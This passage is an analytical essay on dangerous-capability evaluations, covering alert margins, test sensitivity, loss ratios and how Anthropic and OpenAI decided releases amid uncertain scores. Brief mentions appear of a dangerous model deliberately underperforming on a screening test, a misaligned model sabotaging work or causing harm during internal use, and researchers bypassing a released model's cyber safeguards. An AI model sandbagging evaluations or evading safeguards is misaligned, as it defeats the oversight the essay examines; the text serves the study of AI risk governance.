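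Each part of this translation involves a judgement. Anthropic decided that diagnosing old problems is a fair proxy for research, although researchers also choose which problems to work on. It left out tasks that Mythos Preview could already do reliably, which lowers the scores and changes what 85 percent means. The 85 percent figure is also an opinion about how a hypothetical model would score. If the right figure were 70 percent, Model 2 would be about 7 points below it instead of 22. OpenAI's indicative scores for High capability in biology range from 31 to 80 percent, depending on the test.

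### How large the margin has to be

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required the company to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The policy also set a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would trigger a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model was expected to become dangerous.

In the worst case under these rules, a model scores just below the alarm level on one test, and its effective compute then grows fourfold before the next. It now has two thirds of the effective compute at the capability threshold. This leaves a factor of 1.5 to cover all other errors, including any underestimate of the model's capabilities on the first test.

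Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say how large it should be. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because teams were spending their time running frequent tests instead of improving them. Both reasons are fair, but without a number, outsiders can no longer use the calculation above to see how little room is left.

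If the interval between tests is measured in effective compute rather than months, faster progress automatically leads to more frequent tests. When effective compute grows ninefold per year, it grows threefold in six months, well within the old buffer. If the exponential growth rate doubled, to 81-fold per year, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months, and a model could go from just below the alarm to past the capability threshold between two tests six months apart.

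Under Google DeepMind's framework, an alert is meant to go off when a model might reach the capability threshold before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company can lower the alert threshold or test more often. The EU's Code of Practice goes further, requiring safety margins that allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and people getting around safeguards, but it gives no figures for these margins.

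For the capability side of the margin, the calculation is

alert threshold = capability threshold − (u + r × t + e)

Here u is how much the test may underestimate what the model can do with existing methods, r is the rate at which models improve, t is the time between tests, and e is how much more people may get from the model with methods discovered later. Keeping u and e separate avoids counting the same missed technique twice.

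Percentage scores are a poor scale for this sum because going from 90 to 95 percent may take a bigger improvement than going from 50 to 55, so this example uses points on a capability index like Epoch AI's. Suppose the capability threshold is 150 points, a test may underestimate a model by 5 points, and later methods may raise its score by 4. Mowshowitz equates 1.5 points on Anthropic's version of the index with about a month of progress, so models gain about 9 points between tests six months apart. The margin is then 5 + 9 + 4 = 18 points, which puts the alert threshold at 132.

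Evaluators can convert both thresholds to test scores with Epoch AI's formula. On a test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at the capability threshold is 10 points above the difficulty and scores σ(0.1 × 10), or 73 percent. A model at the alert threshold is 8 points below the difficulty and scores σ(0.1 × −8), or 31 percent.

| | Margin | Alert threshold | Score at the alert threshold |
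|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months | 18 points | 132 | 31% |
| Tests every three months | 13.5 points | 136.5 | 41% |
| Tests every six months, progress twice as fast | 27 points | 123 | 15% |

Chance alone can use up most of the 5 points allowed for underestimation. If the test has 100 independent questions, a model that should score 31 percent will score 23 percent or less about one time in twenty. That lowers its index by about 4 points, leaving 1 point for errors caused by poor prompting and broken tools.

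A wide margin also produces false positives. If the test measures capability correctly, models improving at 1.5 points a month will set off the alert 12 months before they reach the capability threshold. Every alarm during that year would be a false positive relative to that threshold, and if alarms lead directly to safeguards, the developer would pay for those safeguards early.

The formula assumes that if a model sets off the alarm, the developer holds it back until the safeguards are ready. If the developer keeps releasing stronger models in the meantime, the margin also has to cover their gains in capability.

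### What weak tests do to the warning time

A margin is useful only if evaluators notice when an AI system enters it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how evaluators might miss this. The model puts danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and AI systems gain one unit per step. Evaluators record the highest level of danger that any test detects. Tests for levels above the system's true level never detect anything, so the recorded level can be too low but never too high.

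If the tests have a constant detection rate k per unit of danger, and the system's true level is b, the chance that the evaluators record at least level a is

1 − e^(−k(b − a))

Bova and colleagues compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Detection rates (k) of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. Among the threshold crossings they detected, the sensitive tests were half a step late on average and the weaker tests 1.5 steps late. The weaker tests also missed just under 10 percent of crossings altogether and underestimated the danger more. When k is constant, the average error settles at about 1/k, which is 0.5 units for the sensitive tests and 2 for the weaker ones.

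The researchers then reduced both detection rates to 0.1 above level 6, to simulate evaluators who lacked the resources to write harder tests. The sensitive tests still missed only about 10 percent of crossings because they worked well between levels 5 and 6, while the weaker tests missed 40 percent. When the threshold was above level 6, both sets missed more than 80 percent. In another version, the evaluators concentrated on tests above level 6 and neglected those below it. With the sensitive tests, they then detected the crossing about a step later than before, and until then they greatly underestimated the danger.

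The same formula shows how much an alert threshold helps. If the evaluators set it at 4, one unit below the capability threshold, the sensitive tests have an 86 percent chance of raising the alarm by the time a system reaches 5, and the weaker tests have a 39 percent chance. Setting the alert threshold at 3 increases those chances to 98 and 63 percent. The weaker tests would need a margin of 6 units to reach 95 percent, but the capability threshold is only 5 units above zero. More sensitive tests may therefore help more than a wider margin.

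Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, and a time step in their model could be a month or a year. Their formula also treats each test as an independent chance to detect the danger. Real tests often share a weakness, such as the same poor scaffold, and then a wider margin improves detection less than the formula predicts. An early alarm also helps only if people believe it, and Bova and colleagues warn that staff on a tight deadline may dismiss the first warnings as false positives and put their effort into justifying the dismissal.

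### When tests saturate

As models get stronger, developers increasingly have to assess them at capability levels that existing tests cover poorly. A model that passes all the easy tests may still be some way below the capability threshold, but evaluators no longer have a test that measures how far.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that most of the autonomy evaluations behind Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report were saturated, so Anthropic's conclusion about the threshold for automated AI research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Researchers who use a model every day may understand its weaknesses better than they could from any benchmark, but 16 is a small number, and all of them worked for the company whose model they were judging. In August, Anthropic reported that its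 task-based research evaluations had begun to "saturate", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

The obvious remedy is a harder test, but one may not exist. Scores on CoBench can still rise because Anthropic removed the tasks that a recent model could do reliably. Anthropic can repeat this only while enough tasks remain, and the tasks come from problems that people have already solved. A test of month-long research projects would take a long time to write and run, and models would keep improving in the meantime.

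A developer can instead watch for the effect it is worried about, as Anthropic does when it checks whether AI progress has doubled in speed. Such a measure never saturates, but it gives less warning, because the acceleration has already begun by the time the doubling is visible. Anthropic's threshold also covers a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. This could give earlier warning, but it relies on a forecast.

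### From thresholds to overall risk

Before 2026, if a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic's policy required the company to have specified safeguards in place before going further. Version 3 of the policy still describes capability thresholds, but crossing one triggers fewer automatic requirements. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it considers capabilities, safeguards and the remaining risk together and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

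The thresholds are now part of a set of recommendations for the whole industry. At each one, a developer should make a "strong argument" that, for example, its model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that some of these recommendations used to be commitments Anthropic made on its own. Anthropic still commits to some measures whatever its competitors do. At both weapons thresholds, for example, it will keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include classifiers and access controls.

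Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Tests chosen years in advance may miss new dangers, or may give a warning when a model is still far from dangerous. A fixed list of safeguards can also become outdated. And the total risk depends on every developer, so if one careful company stopped while the others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

The evidence about scores also gives a reason for the change. A test that can't place a model within 20 points of a threshold can't support a rule that depends on which side of the threshold the model is on. A Risk Report can state that uncertainty and describe what the safeguards would do if the model is more capable than expected. Risk Reports also give outsiders more to examine. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of them, now praises them for revealing alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

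But it is harder to show that a developer has broken a rule that requires a strong argument. If a policy requires action at 50 percent and a model scores 55, an outsider can point to the score, whereas an outsider who finds a safety argument weak can only disagree with it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate.

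Changing the thresholds makes this problem worse. Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading developer would probably modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it is technically below the threshold. He thinks developers should be able to relax their rules, since they would otherwise avoid making strict ones, but that they should need much better evidence to do so, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. For AI research, the definition of a crossing changed three times in six months, in February, April and July. The May and July revisions do not prove that Anthropic moved its thresholds to avoid a crossing.

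Outside review could make the arguments easier to challenge. METR's review of the February report, for example, disputed how well the evidence supported one conclusion. For that review, METR saw passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR (2026) later published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report, but recommended that readers use the original one.

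The current policy, however, requires outside review in only two cases. One is when a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review, which it had not done for the August report. A missed crossing could therefore prevent the review that might have caught it.

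### Warning levels before the threshold

Adding intermediate levels with milder consequences is one way to keep thresholds that outsiders can check without tying drastic measures to an uncertain score. Anthropic writes in its policy that it may be sensible to set earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, with less demanding versions of the same safeguards.

Anthropic has used such levels before. In 2024 it turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy and maintain itself, into a checkpoint that would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but would not trigger the safeguards themselves. In 2025 it divided its AI research threshold into two levels, the lower of which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3 has a single AI research threshold, the ability to replace the whole research staff or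 double the speed of progress.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes a threshold at which AI makes a developer's software progress three times as fast, with early warning signs before it. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality used to halve every 12 months, it would halve every 4 at the threshold. Forethought counts only software, but its tripling matches Anthropic's doubling under the growth rates in Anthropic's example. Algorithms there improve threefold a year, so tripling their pace would give a 27-fold gain (3 × 3 × 3). The usual threefold growth in computing power brings the total to 81-fold, the same as under Anthropic's threshold.

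An earlier warning could then be a doubling of the software pace. On the same figures, algorithms would improve ninefold a year and effective compute would grow 27-fold, which is one and a half times the normal rate of progress. A developer could also use a test score, such as 60 percent on CoBench, which would have flagged Model 2 but not Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

The developer would have to publish the intermediate level and its consequence before testing the model. The consequence could be an outside review of the next Risk Report, or a second round of tests with more elicitation. Both are far less disruptive than delaying a release, so the developer could set the level low and would have less reason to explain away a result that reaches it. Intermediate levels still need tests that are not saturated, though, and a developer could rewrite these levels as easily as it rewrites the thresholds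 above them.

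## Which error is worse, and how much of each is tolerable?

Widening the margin below a capability threshold reduces missed dangers but produces more false alarms. To choose a margin, a developer has to decide how bad a missed danger (a false negative) is relative to a false alarm (a false positive). The loss ratio, L, expresses this as the harm from one false negative divided by the harm from one false positive. A developer can set L without measuring either harm in dollars or lives.

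### The release rule

Suppose that after all its tests, a developer thinks a model has a probability q of being dangerous. It can release the model as it is or add safeguards first. Let C_FN be the average cost of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, allowing for the chance that nobody misuses it. Let C_FP be the cost of putting safeguards on a harmless model. Releasing the model as it is has an expected cost of q × C_FN, and adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP. Releasing it is the better choice if

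q × C_FN ≤ (1 − q) × C_FP

Since L = C_FN / C_FP, this means that q / (1 − q) ≤ 1 / L, or

q ≤ 1 / (1 + L)

If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should release the model without extra safeguards only if the probability that the model is dangerous is at most 1/101, or 0.99 percent. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the limit is 0.1 percent. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) explains that engineers can use the same kind of ratio to decide whether to approve an industrial process.

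Kaur gives an equivalent rule for the evidence a developer needs. The odds after a test are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result, so a clean result is enough if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

With L = 100 and even prior odds, the likelihood ratio must be at most 0.01. The table shows how many independent clean trials are needed to reach that ratio if an acceptable model causes harm half as often as an unacceptable one. The middle column gives Kaur's figures, and the last column applies the same formula to a model with a 5 percent prior probability of being dangerous.

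| Harm rate of the unacceptable model | Clean trials needed from even odds | Clean trials needed from 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 330 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | about 3,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | about 33,200 |

A developer that starts with a 5 percent probability that its model is unacceptable needs only about a third as many trials as one that starts at 50 percent, so who chooses the prior matters a great deal. A test that better distinguishes unacceptable models from acceptable ones reduces the number of trials far more. If a red team succeeds against 90 percent of unacceptable models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, three independent failed attempts are enough, even starting at 50 percent.

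### A hundred models

Suppose developers test 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. The test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. On average, the results are:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harmless | 19 | 76 | 95 |
| Total | 23.5 | 76.5 | 100 |

Only 19 percent of the flagged models are dangerous (4.5 out of 23.5), although the test flags 90 percent of dangerous models. Harmless models are so much more common that even a modest error rate among them produces most of the flags. Of the cleared models, 0.65 percent are dangerous (0.5 out of 76.5). That is low enough for release if L is 100, where the limit is 0.99 percent, but too high if L is 1,000, where the limit is 0.1 percent.

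If weak elicitation cuts the sensitivity to 0.6, the test clears 2 dangerous models instead of 0.5, and 2.6 percent of cleared models are dangerous. A clean result then no longer justifies release at L = 100. The developer would have trouble noticing the change, because the average number of flagged models falls only from 23.5 to 22. To justify release, the test needs a sensitivity of about 0.85 at L = 100 and more than 0.98 at L = 1,000. Better specificity helps little. At the original sensitivity, raising specificity from 0.8 to 0.95 only lowers the share of dangerous models among those cleared from 0.65 to 0.55 percent.

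The developers could also ignore the test and treat all the models alike. If one false alarm costs 1 unit, the total costs are:

| Policy | Cost at L = 100 | Cost at L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Release all 100 models without safeguards | 500 | 5,000 |
| Put safeguards on all 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Follow the test, sensitivity 0.9 | 69 | 519 |
| Follow the test, sensitivity 0.6 | 219 | 2,019 |

At L = 100, following the better test leads to the smallest loss, but following the weaker one leads to more than twice the loss of putting safeguards on every model. At L = 1,000, putting safeguards on every model leads to a much smaller loss than following either test. Even the better test can change the decision only if L is between about 4 and 152. Below that range, developers should release even the flagged models without safeguards, and above it they should add safeguards even to the cleared ones.

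### Twenty releases

A risk of 0.65 percent looks small for one release, but the industry makes many. Over 20 independent releases of cleared models, the chance that at least one is dangerous is

1 − (1 − 0.0065)^20 ≈ 12 percent

With the weaker test, it is about 40 percent.

The rule for a single release may still be strict enough. If the losses from missed dangers simply add up, applying the rule to each release separately also gives the lowest total loss. But a society may want to limit the chance of ever suffering a catastrophe. To keep the chance of releasing any dangerous model below 1 percent over 20 releases, the limit for each release would have to be 0.05 percent, which corresponds to a loss ratio of about 2,000.

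The 12 percent figure also assumes that errors on different models are unrelated. Successive models from one developer often go through the same tests, so a method that misses a skill in one model may miss it in the next. The chance of at least one miss is then lower than 12 percent, but the average number of misses is the same, so a test that misses one dangerous model is more likely to miss several.

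A developer may reply that a second dangerous model adds little harm if a first is already on the market. This argument relies on marginal risk, the extra risk compared with some baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that developers use different baselines, including their own previous models and their competitors'. A rising baseline can hide growth in total risk.

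### What the alarm leads to

The loss ratio also depends on what the developer does after an alarm. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes an average loss of 1,000 units. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests would prevent 90 percent of that loss, but would cause a loss of 1 unit if the model were harmless. Delaying the release would prevent the whole loss, but would cause a loss of 50 units if the model were harmless.

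| Action | Harm prevented if the model is dangerous | Cost if it is harmless | Loss ratio | Act if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a classifier | 900 | 1 | 900 | 0.11% |
| Delay, if there is no classifier | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Delay, if there is already a classifier | 100 | 50 | 2 | 33% |

A model that the better test cleared, with a 0.65 percent chance of being dangerous, should get the classifier but needn't be delayed. A flagged model, at 19 percent, should be delayed if there is no classifier, but can be released with one if the classifier works well enough. If the classifier prevented only half the harm, delaying would prevent the other 500 units, the limit would fall to 9 percent, and the developer should delay the flagged model. The developer can't decide this from a capability test alone, because the test doesn't measure the safeguards.

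Anthropic faced a similar choice with Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with strict safeguards that it released to the public in June 2026. Waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic instead released the model with almost all biology requests blocked, so people could use it for everything else.

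Three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic had to suspend it. Amazon researchers had found a way around its cyber safeguards, and the US government responded by barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, most of whom had no access until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass had exposed nothing unusual, since every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but if it is right, a false alarm kept most users from the model for nearly three weeks.

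Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. These extra blocks are much less disruptive than a shutdown, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model and the user still gets an answer.

Even this smaller harm matters to users. At launch, the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the interventions still became a major complaint among developers, and that one company founder said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them. Anthropic has since reduced them repeatedly. In November it reported about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than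 with Fable 5.1, including 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 percent fewer in biology. Anthropic also says the new safeguards are just as robust, according to Help Net Security.

A company would be unlikely to work so hard to reduce blocks if they did it no harm. But these figures count blocked requests, whereas a false positive in an evaluation means wrongly judging a whole model to be dangerous. Safeguards also block harmless requests to models that really are dangerous, so the figures show that safeguards are a burden, but not how often developers impose them on models that don't need them.

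Blocks can also fall because the developer has decided to allow more, not because the classifier has become more accurate. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, part of the cut in cyber interventions in September came from letting Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. That helps people fix the flaws, but attackers can use it too.

### A screen and a second test

Developers can reduce false alarms without missing many more dangers by testing in two stages. They first run a cheap, sensitive screen that flags anything suspicious, then run a more expensive and specific test on only the flagged models. Some developers already do this informally by using question sets to decide which models need expert red-teaming.

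Suppose the second test has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, and its errors are unrelated to the screen's. The table shows what the second test adds to the example of 100 models at L = 100.

| Procedure | False alarms | Missed dangers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test alone (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.8) | 19 | 0.5 | 69 |
| Original test, then the second test | 0.95 | 0.73 | 73 |
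| More sensitive screen (0.98 and 0.6), then the second test | 1.9 | 0.35 | 36 |

Adding the second test removes 18 false alarms, but the second test also wrongly clears some dangerous models that the original test had flagged. At L = 100, these extra misses outweigh the avoided false alarms. The two-stage procedure becomes worthwhile when the developers also make the original test more sensitive. Used alone, the more sensitive test would raise many false alarms, flagging 38 of the 95 harmless models, but the second test clears 36 of them.

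The developers would have to run the second test on 43 models instead of 24, and the table does not include that cost. The saving also shrinks if both tests make the same mistakes. A harmless model that knows a lot of biology may score high on a question set and then also seem dangerous to the red team. A dangerous model that deliberately underperforms on the first test never reaches the second.

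### Severe and irreversible harm

Many people who worry about catastrophic misuse would accept a lot of false alarms to prevent one missed danger. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology requests. It expected to frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". False alarms are also easier to correct than missed dangers. Within two months, Anthropic had narrowed the classifier blocking these requests so that it intervened about 85 percent less often in biology, whereas nobody can recall a released pathogen or delete every copy of a model's weights once they are public.

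If L is high enough, this argument makes testing pointless, because every model has some chance of being dangerous and the developer should restrict all of them whatever the results. False alarms can also do irreversible harm. If a restriction delays a new drug by a year, some patients who could have lived will die. Anthropic believes that AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine, yet after the August update Fable 5 still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

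The argument from severity therefore best supports safeguards that impose little burden and are easy to remove, such as a classifier that the developer can later narrow. It gives weaker support for withholding a model indefinitely, because the harm from a false alarm then grows with every month of delay.

### The burden on defenders and researchers

Critics of heavy restriction point out that it often hinders people who are trying to prevent harm. Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5 to a limited group of cyber defenders, and had recently expanded the programme to about 200 organisations. Chris Boehm, a technology executive at the security company Zero Networks, told Help Net Security that a capability confined to 200 organisations hardly helps the industry. He thinks defenders can keep up with attackers only if everyone can use such models to check their own code. If attackers can get similar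 help elsewhere, the harm from a false alarm includes the attacks that defenders could have stopped with the model, which lowers L.

Restrictions can also damage trust in the developer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes the reaction when people learned that Fable 5 would quietly give worse answers to prompts that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling". Anthropic apologised and made the intervention visible to users. Its statement, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), said that hidden safeguards could be targeted more narrowly, with very few false positives, while visible ones took longer to get right because they had to withstand people probing them for weaknesses. Anthropic had therefore reduced one harm of false alarms in a way that lost users'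 trust, and a count of blocked requests would not have shown that loss.

Frequent false alarms can also make people ignore warnings. In the worked example, about four out of five alarms are false. An employee who has seen several false alarms may dismiss the next alarm, even if it is correct.

Developers can lower the burden on defenders by giving them more access than the general public. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this differential access. Anthropic has one programme for vetted security professionals and another for life scientists, and both offer models with looser safeguards. But legitimate users have to apply and wait. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the model as much as a bank does, but find it harder to pass the vetting.

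Developers could protect trust in warnings by saying in advance that most alarms from a screen will be false. An alarm with a 19 percent chance of being right is a poor reason to cancel a release, but it strongly justifies another test, because the model is nearly four times as likely to be dangerous as an untested one.

### Uncertain costs and priors

All these calculations use invented numbers, and a formula can make such guesses look like measurements. Nobody knows what share of new models is dangerous, and estimates of the harm from a missed danger can differ by a factor of a thousand. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with such high uncertainty and such severe possible harm, partly because it cannot easily account for harms that no one can quantify. It is also unclear how to combine risks as different as cyberattacks, weapons and the erosion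 of trust into one judgement.

However, a developer that refuses to choose a loss ratio still assumes one when it decides whether to release a model. For example, a developer that releases a model with a 0.65 percent chance of being dangerous is acting as if a missed danger were at most 152 times as bad as a false alarm. The formula makes that assumption visible, so other people can dispute it.

Sometimes even a rough range is enough. Ziosi and colleagues mention robust decision-making, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many plausible futures. In the worked example, this means checking the decision under different priors and sensitivities. The table shows the highest loss ratio at which a developer should release a cleared model without safeguards, holding specificity at 0.8.

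| Prior probability of danger | Sensitivity 0.9 | Sensitivity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 792 | 198 |
| 5% | 152 | 38 |
| 20% | 32 | 8 |

If the loss ratio is 1,000, the model needs safeguards in all six cases, so the developers don't have to agree on a prior. If it is 5, they can release the model in all six. For loss ratios in between, the answer depends on numbers that nobody knows well, and Ziosi and colleagues' objection is strong. A developer in this range would learn more by measuring the test's sensitivity on a model known to have the capability than by trying to estimate the loss ratio more precisely.

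### Where the burden of proof falls

Barnett and Thiergart have a more basic objection, which is that evaluations should not be the main way to ensure AI systems are safe. Evaluators can't show that they have found everything a model can do, so they can't put a firm lower limit on the sensitivity of their tests. In the worked example, someone who gives a clean result no weight still has the prior probability of 5 percent, which is too high for release if L is more than 19. The rule may also be applied too late, because a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe during training or internal use, before anyone decides whether to release it. Barnett and Thiergart write that evaluations can show the latest point at which someone has to act, but warn against mistaking evaluations for guarantees.

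If that is right, a developer should have to show that its model is safe before releasing it, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. It could present a safety case that states and defends its assumptions. According to the formula, at L = 100 and a prior of 5 percent, the developer would have to show, as part of this, that its test catches at least 85 percent of dangerous models.

But moving the burden of proof doesn't create better evidence, because much of a safety case would rely on the same evaluations. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies, and that a well-structured argument can create a false sense of safety when some risks are unknown. A standard that no developer can meet amounts to a ban, and society also loses the benefits of the harmless models. Some people would accept that for the most dangerous capabilities, but they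 should count it as a loss.

The strongest reason to put the burden on developers may be that they don't bear all the losses their mistakes cause. A developer bears much of the loss from a false alarm, through lost sales and annoyed customers, but only part of the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose a missed danger causes society 1,000 times as much loss as a false alarm, and the developer would bear all the loss from the false alarm but only a tenth of the loss from the missed danger. Its own loss ratio is then 100, so it would release a model with a 0.65 percent chance of being dangerous, although society's limit is 0.1 percent. It could do this even if its tests were accurate and its calculations honest. Competition adds to the pressure to release, since a cautious developer may lose customers to a less cautious one.

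In US aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers must meet it. An AI regulator could similarly set the loss ratio or the highest acceptable probability of danger. The developer would still have to estimate how likely its model is to be dangerous, so the regulator would also need to check the prior and the sensitivity used in that estimate.

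## What have developers decided when the scores left them unsure?

No developer has published the loss ratio it uses, but a release decision shows which error it preferred to risk. Several times in 2025 and 2026, test results could not settle whether a model had reached a threshold, and Anthropic or OpenAI had to decide anyway.

### Precautions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had not applied to any earlier model. These protections included stronger security for the model's weights and classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 protections for any model that reached its threshold for known weapons.

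In one of Anthropic's tests, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average and those without it 25 percent, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the added risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would not. The ratio for Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but each score had a margin of error of about 13 points. If the true score without the model were 20 percent, the ratio would be above 3.

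Anthropic decided that this result was too close to the threshold to rule the capability out. It applied protections without having established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, knowingly risking a false positive. It called the protections provisional and expected the classifiers to affect only a narrow range of topics.

In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar choice about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and switched on the matching safeguards, although it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This also risked a false positive. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way a month later. Once a developer has built the classifiers for one model, it can add them to the next with little extra work, so the later decision is weaker evidence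 of how the developer weighs the two errors.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic handled doubts about AI research differently when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Its lower threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The automated tests were close to saturation, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. It would rule out the capability if most respondents thought the model could not do a junior researcher's job and most put their own speed-up below threefold. Heavy users reported a median speed-up of twofold, which met the second condition, but their mean was above threefold and would not have met it.

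Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with Anthropic's verdicts on Opus 4.5 but considered the published evidence for them weak. He wrote that he would have been much less sure if he had seen only the system card. He relied instead on the model's similarity to earlier ones, on METR's time horizons, and on guesses about tests that Anthropic had not fully described.

His main objection was to the majority rule. If a quarter of the staff believed the model could replace a junior researcher, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could, yet the model would still pass. He found similar weaknesses in the cybersecurity and biology evaluations. Most of the cybersecurity tests were saturated, and Anthropic stated no threshold for that domain. In biology, the verdict on the more serious threshold depended mostly on a written uplift trial whose result was extremely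 close to the limit.

Greenblatt wanted research tasks that take a person a week or two, a survey of people who had used the model for at least that long, and outside review of the biology results. He would also have accepted Anthropic saying openly that it was no longer judging some thresholds and was only guessing that the model was below them. He still thought Anthropic probably evaluated capabilities better than other companies.

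By the time Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence that a model was below the capability threshold, as the company acknowledged. In one test, a model has to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic had set a mark at a 300-fold speed-up, which it took to represent 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold.

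Anthropic again relied on a survey for its verdict, this time of 16 employees. None of them thought that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold. By the formula for clean results, zero out of 16 is compatible with up to 17 percent of similar employees holding the opposite view. That calculation accounts only for chance in who answered. METR also criticised how Anthropic had framed the survey and how coarse its questions were, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

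METR also objected that Anthropic had argued mainly about whether AI could fully replace researchers, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before then. This objection became more important later in the year.

In both cases Anthropic risked a false negative. But it did publish a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, one of the steps that crossing the threshold would have required. Publishing a report takes far less work than putting the full set of safeguards in place.

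OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day that Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Each model had reached thresholds that its developer considered necessary but not sufficient for a dangerous capability. OpenAI treated its model as High in cybersecurity although it had no definitive evidence, and offered vetted security professionals a route to fuller access. Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion about its own model from evidence that was inconclusive for the same reason. OpenAI risked burdening users unnecessarily, while Anthropic risked leaving out protections that its model needed.

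### Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic used a new argument about AI research for Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated that its employees had become about four times as productive, but that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the fortyfold figure. It estimates that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies a figure of around eight. If Redwood is right, a fourfold gain would already be close to enough to double the pace of progress.

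In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, and called this a much less clear judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model acknowledges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the threshold wording that Anthropic replaced in May, significant help could be enough, so the same evidence might have been recorded as a crossing. The verdict may therefore reflect the revision as well as the tests, and if it was wrong, it was a false negative.

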